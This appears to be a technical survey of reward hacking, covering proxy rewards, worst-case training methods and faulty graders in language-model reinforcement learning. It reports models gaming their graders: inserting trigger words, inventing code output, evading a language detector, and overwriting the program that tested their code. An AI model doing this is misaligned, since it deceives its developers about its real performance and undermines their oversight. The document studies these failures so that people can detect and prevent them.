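Because $\ln x\le x-1$, the last sum is at most $\sum_a w(a)-1$, which is never positive. The loss therefore can't exceed the KL penalty. It equals the penalty when $w=\pi$, so the worst change is $D(a)=b\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$.

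Suppose a chatbot's reference policy gives long and short answers equally often, and after training with $b=1$ the chatbot gives long answers 90% of the time. The worst change lowers the reward for long answers by $\ln 1.8=0.588$ and raises the reward for short ones by 1.609, since $\ln 0.2=-1.609$. This change is allowed because $0.5\times1.8+0.5\times0.2=1$. The chatbot's average reward falls by $0.9\times0.588-0.1\times1.609=0.368$, which equals the KL penalty.

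If giving long answers 90% of the time is the best policy under this penalty, the proxy must rate long answers 2.197 above short ones, say 2.197 and 0. After the worst change, both are worth 1.609, so no mix of long and short answers earns more than any other. The same calculation applies to every state of an MDP. In a small grid world with a prize next to some water, Brekelmans and colleagues found that the worst-case change lowered the reward for stepping towards the prize and raised it for stepping towards the water.

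The set is an odd way to describe a designer's doubts. A designer might simply suspect that the proxy overrates long answers by 0.5 and rates short ones correctly, but the set excludes this case because the average of $e^{D}$ would be 1.32. If the suspicion were right, the chatbot would lose 0.45, which is more than the penalty.

The guarantee also sets only a minimum reward, so the agent can still do worse than its reference policy. If short answers are really worth 3 and long ones 2.197, the change is within the set, and the trained chatbot averages 2.28. That is above the guaranteed 1.609 but below the 2.60 that the reference policy would have averaged.

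### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The simplest guarantee that training on the proxy won't make things worse would be a proxy whose average never rises when the average true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called such a proxy unhackable and showed that it hardly ever exists. Because average reward is linear in the occupancy measure, some change of policy raises the proxy's average and lowers the true reward's, unless the two rewards rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

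Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that designers usually choose a proxy reward by picturing normal behaviour and finding something that goes along with success. In normal traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed looks like a reasonable reward for a few self-driving cars that help to regulate the flow. But when Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed in a simulator, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

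They first shift and scale the proxy $P$ and the true reward $R$ so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Under their definition, the proxy is correlated with the true reward at level $\rho>0$ if the average of $P\cdot R$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits is $\rho$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount where the reference policy never goes. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so the rewards can differ greatly there and still be correlated.

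This suggests penalising the agent for visiting situations that are rare under the reference policy. Let $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ be the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference policy, here as shares of their time. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right).$$

If $m$ is the trained policy's average proxy reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that its average true reward is at least

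$$\frac1\rho\left(m-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both averages are in standard deviations above the reference policy. ORPO, their training method, maximises the expression in brackets. It repeats these steps:

1. Collect states and actions from the current policy and from the reference policy.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. Its output gives an estimate of $\mu/\mu_0$ for each state and action.
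3. Subtract a penalty proportional to that estimate from each proxy reward.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, so it can miss small changes whose effects add up. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by that measure, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a bound like theirs. Chi-squared divergence also penalizes events that are rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. A situation that the agent visits 1,000 times as often as the reference policy counts as about 1,000 in the average that defines $\chi^2$, but only $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ in the one that defines KL divergence.

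### The exact worst case

ORPO's bound is valid but loose. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solved for the true reward that is worst for a given policy among all those with correlation $\rho$. A short argument gives the same answer. Write the true reward as

$$R=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is the part that the proxy misses. Under the reference policy, $E$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. The trained policy's average of $E$ is the reference policy's average of $(\mu/\mu_0-1)E$, so it depends on how $E$ lines up with the ratio $\mu/\mu_0$. That ratio has variance $\chi^2$. A part $m^2$ of the variance lies along $P$, where $E$ has no component, so the average of $E$ can't be lower than $-\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$. The trained policy's average true reward is therefore at least

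$$\rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

Max-min training uses the same loop as ORPO but maximises this expression.

Suppose a policy spends all its time in situations that make up 10% of the reference policy's time, so that $\mu/\mu_0=10$ there and $\chi^2=9$. Its average proxy reward is $m=2$. With a correlation of 0.4, the bound is

$$0.4\times2-\sqrt{0.84}\times\sqrt{9-4}=0.80-2.05=-1.25,$$

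so the policy might be 1.25 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.9, it is $1.80-0.97=+0.83$, a guaranteed improvement. ORPO's bound gives −1.87 and +0.77.

The two methods favor different policies, but the exact bound doesn't certify any additional policies as better than the reference policy. When $m$ is positive, both bounds are above zero exactly when $m^2>(1-\rho^2)\chi^2$, which here requires a correlation above 0.745.

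### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on traffic control, insulin control and three other tasks. In a pandemic simulator, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost. In a grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy gave a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered to the robot. For a chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better.

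| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

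The agent trained with ORPO did better than the reference policy in every environment, while the agent trained without a penalty always did worse. ORPO's advantage over the usual KL penalty was largest for insulin and tomatoes. For the chatbot, it was within the variation between runs. Penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent for the chatbot, so that row only compares the two divergences. The table overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy can't measure.

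Liu and colleagues then compared ORPO with max-min training in the same five environments. They ran the reference policies again, and some of the scores changed. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

| Environment | Assumed correlation | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
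| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO in every row, but ORPO had the higher true reward for traffic, the chatbot and the tomatoes. This is roughly what one would expect if the true reward is not the worst one in the set. Liu and colleagues also scored the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 other plausible rewards at each of several correlations. Max-min training had the highest average and the lowest variance over much of that range of correlations, which is stronger evidence for the method than results on a single true reward.

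Every max-min policy in the table has a negative score in the last column. The reference policy scores exactly zero by this measure under every reward in the set, so a perfect optimiser could never end up below zero. Training evidently stopped short of the best solution to the max-min problem. The policies did improve in true reward, but the theorem guaranteed none of those improvements.

### Situations the reference policy never reaches

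Both bounds require that the trained policy never go where the reference policy doesn't. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in such places, so that reward could be arbitrarily low, and a single visit would make the worst case infinitely bad.

ORPO's traffic policy spent 0.038% of its time in situations that the classifier labelled as new. Liu and colleagues suspected that the classifier had too little training to detect them early enough, and with more classifier training the share fell to 0.018%. With max-min training it fell to zero. The worst-case scores exclude runs with such visits, so ORPO's traffic scores are too favourable.

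The tomato world is small enough to list the new situations seen in 1,000 runs. The agent trained with max-min spent 0.001% of its time in them, compared with 0.003% for the agent trained using ORPO with the extra classifier training. Without those visits, that version of ORPO has the better worst case, −1.09 against −1.37. Max-min training does better only if a new situation can be worse than about −13,500 standard deviations. That is hard to imagine in a game about watering tomatoes, but easier to imagine for a self-driving car, where one new situation might be a fatal crash.

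For the pandemic and insulin simulators, the classifier identified no new situations for any method. Liu and colleagues say it may have failed to recognise them, and they have no reliable way to check.

### Too much caution, and how to choose the correlation

Situations that the reference policy rarely reaches cause a milder version of the same problem. The set limits the variance of the true reward under the reference policy, but an event that happens once in a million steps can have a reward 1,000 standard deviations below average and add only 1 to the variance. The worst case for the pandemic can therefore run into the millions. No plausible view of lockdowns gives such a figure, and an agent that guards against it may give up real benefits.

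Liu and colleagues therefore tried a smaller set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. For traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. Training against this set gave a guaranteed improvement of 0.20 standard deviations for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, as long as the true reward used only the proxy's features. But the true rewards depend on features missing from the proxies, which are commuting time for traffic and political cost for the pandemic. With those features included, the worst cases were −0.12 and −0.17. Someone who forgets a feature when writing the proxy will probably also forget it when describing the set.

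The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. The table shows the true reward after max-min training for some of the values Liu and colleagues tried.

| Assumed correlation | Tomatoes (reference 5.96) | Traffic (reference −1,004) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1,428 |
| 0.3 | 7.68 | −750 |
| 0.4 | 8.24 | −733 |
| 0.5 | 7.38 | −1,034 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1,399 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −1,337 |

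Only two of the nine levels they tried for traffic, 0.3 and 0.4, beat the reference policy. They attribute the poor results at low levels to excess caution, but caution can't fully explain them. The most cautious agent would copy the reference policy, which scores 5.96 on the tomatoes, not 0.13. Something must also have gone wrong in the optimisation.

They say they chose the assumed correlation with the best worst-case score. This rule is questionable because assuming a higher correlation shrinks the set of rewards considered, which tends to improve the worst case for a promising policy whether or not the assumption is true. For the tomatoes, a correlation of 0.2 had a better score than the 0.4 they reported (−0.72 against −1.37), although the 0.2 policy also spent far more time in new situations.

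Measuring the correlation would be better. If experts can judge the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, the designer can compute the sample correlation and a confidence interval, and train with the lower end. Suppose the sample correlation is 0.8. With 100 independent judgments, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, so the policy that needed 0.745 might still be worse than the reference policy. With 400 judgments, the lower end rises to 0.76, which is just enough. But rare disasters affect the worst case most, and a sample of 400 will usually contain none.

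### True rewards outside the set

A worst-case guarantee does not hold when the true reward is outside the set, and with a KL penalty this can happen however strong the penalty is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxies with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. For such errors the average of $e^{D/b}$ under the reference policy is infinite for every $b$, so the condition for protection is never met.

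For example, suppose the proxy overrates a one-in-a-million answer by 1,000. A chatbot that gives this answer 1% of the time gains 10 in proxy reward, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08. If the proxy also overrates a one-in-a-trillion answer by a million, giving that answer 0.1% of the time gains 1,000 at a divergence of 0.02. By choosing even rarer answers that the proxy overrates even more, the chatbot can raise its proxy reward without limit while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its answers are on average no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in existing reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed, in which case a KL penalty can work. They warn that future sources of reward may be different.

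Other methods rely on a different sign that the reward may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), for instance, reduces the reward wherever value estimates or annotators disagree. This helps only if the proxy's errors are larger in those places, and it doesn't correct errors that all the estimates and annotators share.

### Treating means as ends

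A proxy can be almost perfectly correlated with the true reward and still lead to the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an environment with three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step it can try to leave, which succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state.

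Let $\epsilon=0.01$ and $M=100$. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal, and so gives that state a proxy reward of 1 instead of −1. An agent that stays there forever earns 1 per step in proxy reward, while one that keeps going for the goal earns $101/102=0.99$. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to stay, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

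Marklund and colleagues call this error conflation of reward and value, where a state's value includes the rewards it leads to later. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up in the intermediate state if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, a proxy that mixes 97% reward with 3% value is enough to cause this.

If the reference policy is the one that always moves on, the correlation between this proxy and the true reward is 0.9998, so the proxy would look very good to a designer who checked the correlation. Max-min training would still reject the bad policy, which always stays in the intermediate state. An agent following it is in that state 102 times as often as one following the reference policy, so $\chi^2=101$ and the bound is −0.20 standard deviations, almost exactly what the agent would lose. This protection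 depends on not rounding the correlation up to 1 and on having a reference policy that already reaches the goal.

Learned rewards are prone to this error because people's choices depend on what they expect to happen next. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. The standard way to learn a reward from choices between short clips of behaviour assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. If they also consider where the clip ends, the method counts the rewards they expect afterwards as part of the final state's reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips are single steps and there is enough data, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from such choices. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed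 to the top and stayed there.

He suggests a model of choice that learns reward and value separately. This should reduce the error, but the three-state example shows that even a small remaining error can cause problems.

A more capable agent may do more harm when its reward is imperfect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents that optimise a fixed reward for outcomes in a complex world. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is harmless, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives useful results. A penalty for deviating from the reference policy arguably works similarly, by limiting how far the agent can pursue an imperfect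 reward.

The alternative to fixing the reward is to keep asking what people want. Van Roy points out that the genie who granted King Midas's wish could have checked whether it included food. The worst-case reward can help a designer decide what to ask about. For the max-min traffic policy, the worst weighted sum of the proxy's features put nearly all its weight on the gap between cars and almost none on speed or acceleration, so a traffic engineer should first ask how much that gap matters.

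## Faulty graders in the training of language models

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning need a grader, a program or another model that gives each answer a numerical score. A verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It may compare a solution's final answer with an answer key, or run generated code against unit tests, which check that given inputs produce the expected outputs. A reward model gives a score on a continuous scale.

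Both kinds of grader make mistakes, even when nobody has planted false labels in their training data. Gupta and Joshi (2026) collect many examples in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. A checker that compares strings may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. In an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Language models acting as judges err by accepting wrong answers, and some have approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

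### How GRPO uses the marks

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training with a verifier. For each question it goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
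4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

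### Why the sign of J matters

Let $f_+$ be the false positive rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and $f_-$ the false negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. Define

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

A perfect verifier has $J=1$, and one that guesses at random has $J=0$. If wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, $J$ is negative.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sign of $J$ determines whether the model learns or unlearns. In the simplest version of the argument, an answer is either correct or wrong, and the model gives a wrong one with probability $p$. The verifier makes random errors, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct.

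A correct answer has an average reward of $1-f_-$ and a wrong one has $f_+$, so the difference is $J$. Subtracting the group's average leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it $J/\sigma$. In a large group,

$$\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q=(1-f_-)(1-p)+f_+\,p,$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts.

The model's setting is a number $z$ with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An update moves $z$ in proportion to the advantage of the answer times the derivative of that answer's log-probability. The derivative is $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a correct one. If the average advantages are $A_w$ for wrong answers and $A_c$ for correct ones, the average movement is proportional to

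$$p(1-p)A_w-(1-p)\,p\,A_c=-p(1-p)\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive when $p$ is between 0 and 1, so wrong answers become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. At $J=0$, $p$ drifts by chance. A model that never gives a correct answer can't learn either, because $1-p$ is zero and there are no correct answers to reinforce.

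Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and altering the marks at random. The model's accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

### How much random errors slow learning

If a verifier has $f_+=0.3$ and $f_-=0.2$, then $J=0.5$. When the model gets half its answers wrong, this verifier accepts $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3=55\%$ of them all, so $\sigma$ is 0.497. With a perfect verifier, $J$ would be 1 and $\sigma$ would be 0.5. The ratio $J/\sigma$ is therefore about 1 instead of 2, and the model learns about half as fast.

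These error rates are realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, which gives it a $J$ of 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a $J$ of 0.90.

Rad and colleagues infer that $J=0.5$ roughly doubles the number of training steps, but this holds only when about half the answers are wrong. When 1% are wrong, a perfect verifier gives nearly every answer the same mark, so $\sigma$ falls to 0.099, and dividing by it amplifies the few rejections. The faulty verifier still rejects a fifth of the correct answers, so its $\sigma$ is 0.404 and learning runs at about an eighth of the speed it would with a perfect verifier. According to the equation, the faulty verifier needs 2.3 times as many steps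 to cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and 4.6 times as many to cut it from 50% to 1%.

In the equation, the model still reaches the same end point eventually, which is why Rad and colleagues say that noise affects the rate of learning and not its fate. But real training runs may stop before then. Gupta and Joshi report that, with $J=0.3$, their models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct marks. So $J$ doesn't fully determine the effect of the errors, even when they are random. With a KL penalty, the model settles at a level of accuracy that depends on $J$, and longer training may not close the gap.

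Some models tolerate much noise. One study in the survey reversed the marks on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2 on average. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the marks were reversed, which the equation doesn't predict.

### Gains from random rewards

Another result seems to contradict the equation, which implies that rewards unrelated to the answers, which have $J=0$, should teach a model nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

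One explanation is that GRPO clips, or limits, how far a single update can change an answer's probability, which strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit is reasoning by writing code, which helps it with mathematics. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group of researchers found the clipping effect too small to matter and attributed the gains to the model's strength.

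The studies used different prompts and settings, and the question is still open. The gains largely disappeared on the 2025 questions of a mathematics competition, and Llama models gained little or got worse. A developer therefore can't take a higher score on an old benchmark as evidence that the grader works, at least without a second run with random rewards.

### Errors that the model can trigger

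Random grading errors have no pattern for a model to exploit. But many real graders make errors that follow a pattern, such as overrating answers that contain a certain phrase, and a model can learn to include such features in its answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact verifier is easy to write for this task, so they could add one fault at a time to it and still know the true accuracy. They trained a separate copy of each model with each verifier for 500 steps and tested it on 500 new problems.

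| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

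Random errors mostly delayed learning, although they lowered OLMo's final accuracy by as much as 13.5 points. Faults that a model could trigger did far more damage. Rewarding "Certainly" left both models well below the accuracy they reached with correct grading, and rewarding "python" left them almost unable to do the task.

The two words differ because the models added "Certainly" to the start of an otherwise normal solution, whereas with "python" they wrote something that looked like code and then invented its output.

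A simplified calculation shows why training favours the invented output. Suppose a model's ordinary answers are right 20% of the time and its "python" answers 5% of the time. The ordinary answers earn 0.2 on average, but the "python" answers always earn 1, even when they are wrong, so training shifts the model towards the less accurate method. Once every answer contains the word, every answer earns 1, all the advantages are zero, and training no longer moves the model back towards its ordinary answers.

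Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have if they were graded correctly. It is positive when those answers tend to be better than average. They trained dozens of models, each with a verifier that rewarded a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
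|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that appeared in bad answers ruined the model, which in one case learned to repeat the question's instructions instead of answering. A rare phrase that appeared in bad answers did little harm, because the model learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrase. Phrases that appeared in good answers became more common as those answers did, and then accuracy stopped rising.

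A verifier's error rate before training does little to predict these outcomes. The verifier that rewarded "reason step by" initially accepted roughly 13% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, so its $J$ was about 0.87. Another verifier rejected every answer in English and began with a $J$ close to zero, but training with it succeeded after a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector.

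A verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce a worse model. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because the one-sided fault taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The fault's effect also depends on whether the model finds the trigger. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it.

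### Leaky tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues inserted faults on purpose, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults already present in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task has about three unit tests, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, one with the original tests as the verifier and the other with the added tests. Zhang registered the main predictions and analyses in advance.

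In the main experiment, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the stricter ones. This extra reward mostly reflected easier marking, since both groups of models improved on tasks outside the training set, and the group trained on the stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand.

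About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, and this share stayed roughly constant throughout training. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that failed and found that only 48% were definitely wrong, because the stricter tests also had faults. The main results held in two other families of models, where the share also did not grow during runs of 800 steps.

The average may hide some harm. On new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the first family of models did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests. Another family did better on such tasks after the same training, so the evidence of harm is weak.

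### Why one fault ruined training and the other didn't

The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so a model could learn it once and use it everywhere. A leaky unit test rewards particular wrong programs for a particular task. In the task with the most persistent leak, no two of the 55 definitely wrong programs were the same, so the model had no single trick to learn. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output.

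GRPO also compares answers only within a group. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they have the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour either. Wrong programs gained at the expense of correct ones only in groups where every program that passed was wrong, which were about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. In principle, training on those groups could have made wrong programs more common, but it didn't.

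Gupta and Joshi draw a similar distinction across 58 studies. False positives that the model can exploit lead to a plateau or collapse, while errors it can't exploit reduce its accuracy somewhat or have limited effects. Graders for programming tasks can also be exploited. In one study they cite, a model could overwrite the program that tested its code. By the end of training, it was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

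Zhang's result shows that a leaky verifier can be nearly harmless, but the models were small and trained only briefly. Developers can't assume that the result will hold for stronger models, which might find a general way to pass weak tests.

### How training moves the model away from what the grader knows

A reward model can be accurate when training starts and unreliable later, because it stays fixed while the policy changes. The reward model was trained on answers from earlier models. As the policy improves, it gives answers that are rare or absent in those data, and it drifts towards the ones that the reward model overrates.

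Leo Gao and co-authors measured this overoptimisation in 2023. They trained policies on one reward model, scored the results with a stronger one that stood in for the true reward, and tracked how the gap between the two scores grew. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that when the gap appears depends on the flaw being exploited. When a reward model favoured long answers, true performance peaked early and then declined while the score kept rising. When it favoured agreement with the user, true performance and the score rose together for a long time before diverging. In programming tasks, performance collapsed soon after the model learned to exploit the visible tests, and ended below its starting level.

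Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the error. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on an answer and $w$ the ratio of how often the current policy gives that answer to how often it appears in the reward model's training data. The average error on the policy's own answers is the average of $w\,e$ over the training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

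$$\sqrt{\text{average of }w^2}\;\sqrt{\text{average of }e^2}=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the typical error on the training data and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence that ORPO also penalises.

Suppose the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a certain style makes up 1% of the training data. If the policy comes to use that style in 40% of its answers and otherwise keeps the same mix, then

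$$1+\chi^2=\frac{0.4^2}{0.01}+\frac{0.6^2}{0.99}=16.4,$$

and the average error could be as large as 0.20. If the style made up only 0.1% of the training data, the limit would be 0.63. These are worst cases. The formula also needs the error relative to the true reward, which a developer can't read off from preference labels.

Verifiers can have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report that one model-based verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. They measured this outside reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear how fast such a verifier would fail during training.

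### Measuring errors on the model's own answers

According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has shown that a single fix works against both random and exploitable errors. The developer first has to find out which kind the grader makes, using answers from the model being trained.

To measure the verifier's error rates, the developer can take a random sample of the model's current answers, have a trusted source mark them, and compare those marks with the verifier's. If the verifier accepts 40 out of 400 wrong answers, the estimate of $f_+$, its false positive rate, is 0.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.13. The developer should also read the 40 answers. Unrelated mistakes would probably only slow learning, but if all 40 answers begin with the same phrase, the model may soon use that phrase in every answer.

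Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the error rates at the start and end of training. This makes studies easier to compare, but measuring only at those two points would not reveal a problem in time to save a run. In the experiments with near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

Auditing unit tests before training takes little compute. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts predicted quite well which tasks would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of these rewards. Someone would still have to check the stricter tests, because many of their rejections were wrong.

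If an exact verifier exists but needs too many resources to run at every step, occasional use can help. Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step. With "Certainly" or near misses, training was then delayed but otherwise little affected. With "python", using the verifier at every tenth step was not enough to prevent a collapse, but using it at every second step was. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

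### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the rates of random errors can correct for them, as with swapped preference labels. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}.$$

If a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.4 for an accepted answer and −0.6 for a rejected one. A correct answer then earns $0.8\times1.4-0.2\times0.6=1$ on average and a wrong one earns $0.3\times1.4-0.7\times0.6=0$, the same rewards that an error-free grader would give.

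This correction has no effect if GRPO normalises the rewards afterwards. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns 1.4 and −0.6 into the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values as the advantages. The formula also becomes unstable when $J$ is small, because it divides by $J$.

Their other method needs only the false negative rate, $f_-$. It gives an accepted answer a weight of $f_-$ and a rejected one $f_--1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer has an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and a wrong one has $0.3\times0.2-0.7\times0.8=-0.5$, which is $-J$. On average, training directly lowers the probability of wrong answers only, which makes correct ones more likely. The developer estimates $f_-$ by having a small language model recheck a random share of the rejected answers.

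Cai and colleagues tried this with a rule-based checker on four models and six mathematics benchmarks. The correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Replacing the checker with the small language model worsened the results in all four cases.

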